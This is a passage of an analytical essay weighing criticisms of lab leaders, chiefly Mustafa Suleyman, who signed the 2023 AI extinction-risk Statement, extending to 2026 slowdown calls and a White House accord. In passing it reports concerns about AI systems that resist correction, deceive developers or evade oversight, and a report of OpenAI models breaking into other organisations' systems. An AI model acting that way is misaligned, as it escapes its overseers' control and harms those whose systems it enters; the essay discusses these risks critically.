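Brian Merchant, a technology columnist at the Los Angeles Times, argued in March 2023 that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI was good marketing for an executive like Altman. The newspaper cited his argument in its report on the Statement, *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023). According to an essay in Undark, a science magazine, people who believe AI could end human existence must also believe it is enormously powerful, which helps AI scientists argue that their work is important. Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) quotes Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist, who dismissed the Statement as "a 'look at me' by software people".

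Fear of AI probably does make AI products look powerful, but that doesn't mean people signed the statement for that reason. Hundreds of signatories, many of them university professors, had no AI product to sell, and Hinton had just quit his job at Google. A warning can also be true even if the person giving it profits from it.

Suleyman's interviews in September 2023 suggest that he didn't sign the statement for publicity. He had a new book and a new chatbot, Pi, to promote, but he played down extinction instead of using it to attract attention. When he praised Pi to 80,000 Hours, he presented it as safe, claiming that no jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a chatbot into ignoring its rules) worked on it.

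A broader version of the theory fits Suleyman better. In the same interview he said Inflection would train models 100 times larger than the current frontier within 18 months, and that future models could give individuals the power of organisations or even states. Such statements advertise the technology's power by describing its danger, without relying on claims about extinction.

### Rules that suit the largest firms

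The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz noted that CAIS's funding was opaque and speculated that the campaign might be linked to AI executives' calls for regulation. The Los Angeles Times compared this to the approach of social media companies such as Facebook, which asked for regulation and then had a say in the laws legislators wrote. The worry is regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. A large company can afford auditors, licences and lawyers that a small rival may not be able to.

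One way to test this is to look at what the signatories then asked for. Altman wanted an international agency and Bengio wanted to forbid AI systems from pursuing goals in the real world, a rule that would have hurt the big labs most. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that he wanted three legal requirements:

- companies should have to disclose the size of their latest models
- models should not be able to coach people in making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or bombs
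- nobody should use models for electioneering

The disclosure rule would mostly affect Inflection and its large competitors. The other two rules would also apply to small firms, though Suleyman was thinking mainly of the biggest providers when it came to elections.

Suleyman also wanted limits on open-sourcing future frontier models, which means publishing them for anyone to download and modify. Such limits would help Inflection, which has to compete with free models, and he admitted to "a bit of a total conflict of interest". But he thought it was good that Meta had released its free model, Llama 2, which someone trying only to hurt competitors would be unlikely to say. His suggestion of a licence for recursive self-improvement was more convenient for Inflection, because the company wasn't working on that and the licence would not have restricted it.

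Suleyman was open about wanting to take part in decisions about AI. He said that being at the White House in July 2023, when seven companies signed voluntary commitments, let Inflection "shape the distribution of outcomes" and push safety forward. His critics would object to the influence that the meeting gave AI companies.

Some later evidence supports these critics. In August 2026 the US government met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies to settle a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government kept the rules private and that smaller labs were unhappy. Suleyman's conduct in 2023 fits a mild version of the capture theory, since he wanted influence over the rules and some of his proposals suited Inflection. There is no evidence that he signed the Statement to get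 that influence.

### Distraction from present harms

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, told the Financial Times in June 2023 that spending all our time debating extinction was "an absurd use of our time and the public's mind space". He thought a takeover by a superintelligent AI was exceptionally improbable. *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction 'absurd'* (Mollman, 2023) reports that he was more worried about fake accounts that could flood social media with one narrative, and about people trusting chatbots for medical advice. He was criticizing the March pause letter, but his objection applies equally to the Statement.

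Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in Scientific American that people should focus on the harm AI was already causing. The editors of Nature called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive, in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers.

These critics assume that attention is limited, so worrying about extinction leaves less of it for bias, fraud or lost jobs. Hendrycks rejected this assumption on the day the Statement came out. He said societies can manage several risks at once, and that the choice was not "either/or" but "yes/and".

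Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the assumption on members of the public. They ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines, with opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep differences in tone from affecting the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

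The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table gives the change in those ratings among people who read the existential headlines. The adjusted p-value is roughly the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests.

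| Rating of immediate harms | Study and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

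Only one of the seven estimates is negative. It is the paper's best evidence for distraction, but it just misses the usual 0.05 threshold and did not recur in the larger third study. People in that study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

This counts against Gomez's claim about "the public's mind space", although five headlines in a survey are a weak substitute for years of news coverage. It counts much less against his claim about "our time". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result doesn't show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Although people can worry about two things at once, regulators have a limited number of inspectors and must decide where to send them.

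Suleyman is a poor example of a lab leader who signed the Statement to draw attention away from present harms. By September 2023 he was listing those harms in interviews and making much the same complaint as Gomez, though mostly for tactical reasons. The Statement may still have distracted policymakers.

### Why not stop building it?

PC Gamer's *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry* asked what it considered an obvious question: if the signatories are serious, why do they keep building AI? The charge is that anyone who sincerely thinks a technology might kill everyone would not work on it, so the lab leaders are either insincere or reckless.

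The usual reply is that a company that stops on its own only leaves the work to its competitors and loses any say in how they do it. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin challenged Suleyman over whether he was speeding up the race, since he had called for "buying time" in his book while his company was building one of the world's largest supercomputers.

Suleyman disagreed. He did not think a training run of that size was dangerous in itself, because he saw the main threat as power spreading into too many hands. He also thought the incentives were so strong that "me not participating certainly doesn't reduce the likelihood that these models get developed", and that it was better to take part and do it safely. He said people inside the labs who cared about safety generally believed they had to be "at the coalface" to make progress on it.

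"Certainly" is too strong, because Inflection expected to have 22,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running by December 2023 and was competing with other labs for money and researchers. Its effect on the race was probably small, but not zero. A bigger problem is that every lab can give the same answer, and if they all do, nobody slows down, even if all would prefer to. That is a good argument for rules that bind everyone, and Suleyman did call for such rules.

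Suleyman's own figures are more awkward for him, because they put the models he was about to train at the lower end of the range he thought too dangerous to give away. He said that the models he feared in everyone's hands were "two or three or maybe four orders of magnitude" beyond those of 2023, and he expected Inflection to reach two orders of magnitude, a factor of 100, in 18 months. His position is consistent only if nobody leaks or steals the models.

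Still, the charge of inconsistency mostly fails against Suleyman. He thought the existential danger was about ten years away and would come from capabilities that Inflection wasn't developing. Someone with those beliefs can build a chatbot in good conscience, though they were convenient beliefs for the head of a chatbot company.

### A signature without a plan

Some safety advocates made the more specific complaint in 2023 that Inflection talked about "safety" and "alignment" but had no plan for an AI that escapes human control. If Suleyman's signature was an empty gesture, we would expect Inflection's commitments to contain little that addresses extinction.

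The voluntary White House commitments of July 2023 covered internal and external security testing, cybersecurity, safeguards against insider threats, and ways for outsiders to report vulnerabilities. They also included testing whether a model could copy itself, which was the closest they came to addressing loss of control.

That autumn the British government asked leading AI companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas before its summit at Bletchley Park, according to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Inflection's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023), dated 30 October, answered that request. Among its concrete measures was an in-house safety team, independent of the product teams, that could delay or block a launch. Inflection had hired mental health professionals to look for failures in sensitive conversations, had begun to check whether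 its models posed a biosecurity risk, and had started a small bug bounty programme since July. It monitored the platform for misuse around the clock and supported an international panel on AI safety modelled on the UN's climate panel.

The threats covered in the policy's nine sections are malicious users, leaked models, harmful content and unexpected vulnerabilities. No section discusses an AI that resists correction, deceives its developers or acts on goals of its own. Inflection promises to check that models are safe as they grow, but a failed evaluation only stops a public launch. The policy names no result that would make Inflection stop training, which matters because a system could become dangerous inside the company before release.

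Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risk of AI escaping control, reviewed six other companies' policies in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (So8res, 2023) and judged none of them close to adequate. He left Inflection out because the government had added it late. Matthew Gray, who had helped with the review, then read Inflection's policy and commented that the company said the right things about testing and security but didn't seem to be "grappling with the risks specific to their approach at all". Gray thought an AI companion was especially likely to evade oversight because it has to understand human psychology and influence what people think.

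Suleyman could fairly answer that Inflection's plan was to avoid building autonomous or self-improving systems. He also told 80,000 Hours that models became easier to align as they grew. Inflection relied mostly on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. OpenAI, which used the same method, warned in its policy that "these techniques will not work for superintelligence", because people can't reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves.

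The advocates were therefore right about the missing plan, and this criticism fits Inflection better than any of the others. It's more a criticism of the company than of the signature, because signing the Statement did not require a plan. Inflection did at least stay involved, joining governments and other AI companies in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) statement at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

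### The slowdown calls of September 2026

The same suspicions returned three years later, when several lab leaders called for more specific measures. In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) lists his three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democracies, and cooperation with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed the idea. Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026).

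Many people again saw marketing in Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction. It came weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, and looked to them like either a blunder or a deliberate attempt to frighten people. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that Hinton and other influential figures had given similar estimates for years, so nobody invented the worry for the share sale. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) accepts both that the executives may be trying to fool the public and that AI may kill everyone, which are indeed compatible.

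The 2026 calls are better evidence of sincerity than the 2023 signatures because some of them came with concessions. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators offices, badges and company laptops. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI also put off its own share sale while it worked on safety, which a company trying to profit from the publicity would be unlikely to do. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. According to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), The New York Times also reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models started breaking into other organisations' systems.

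Suleyman told Herrera that "now's the time for coordination" but declined to say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact. He also listed practical obstacles to embedding evaluators, such as finding a neutral third party and agreeing on what the evaluators would do. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, liked the idea of evaluators and welcomed "deliberate pacing", but he repeated the worry about capture, writing that the effort "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities". Microsoft was a few months behind the leading labs, so it had its own reasons to dislike rules written by them.

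On 29 September, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Their six companies agreed to maintain internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to check them, and set up a board committee to review the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, and the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

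Unlike the Statement, the accord commits its signatories to action and doesn't require them to agree that AI could cause extinction. Zuckerberg and Huang could therefore sign it alongside Amodei two weeks after rejecting his slowdown. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, although they may never learn what the auditor found. But none of the promised steps slows development, and Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the text himself, so the accord gives critics a much clearer example of an industry writing its own rules than the Statement did.

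Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). This is weak evidence about Suleyman, since the decision was presumably Nadella's and Microsoft had published its own draft code of conduct two weeks earlier.
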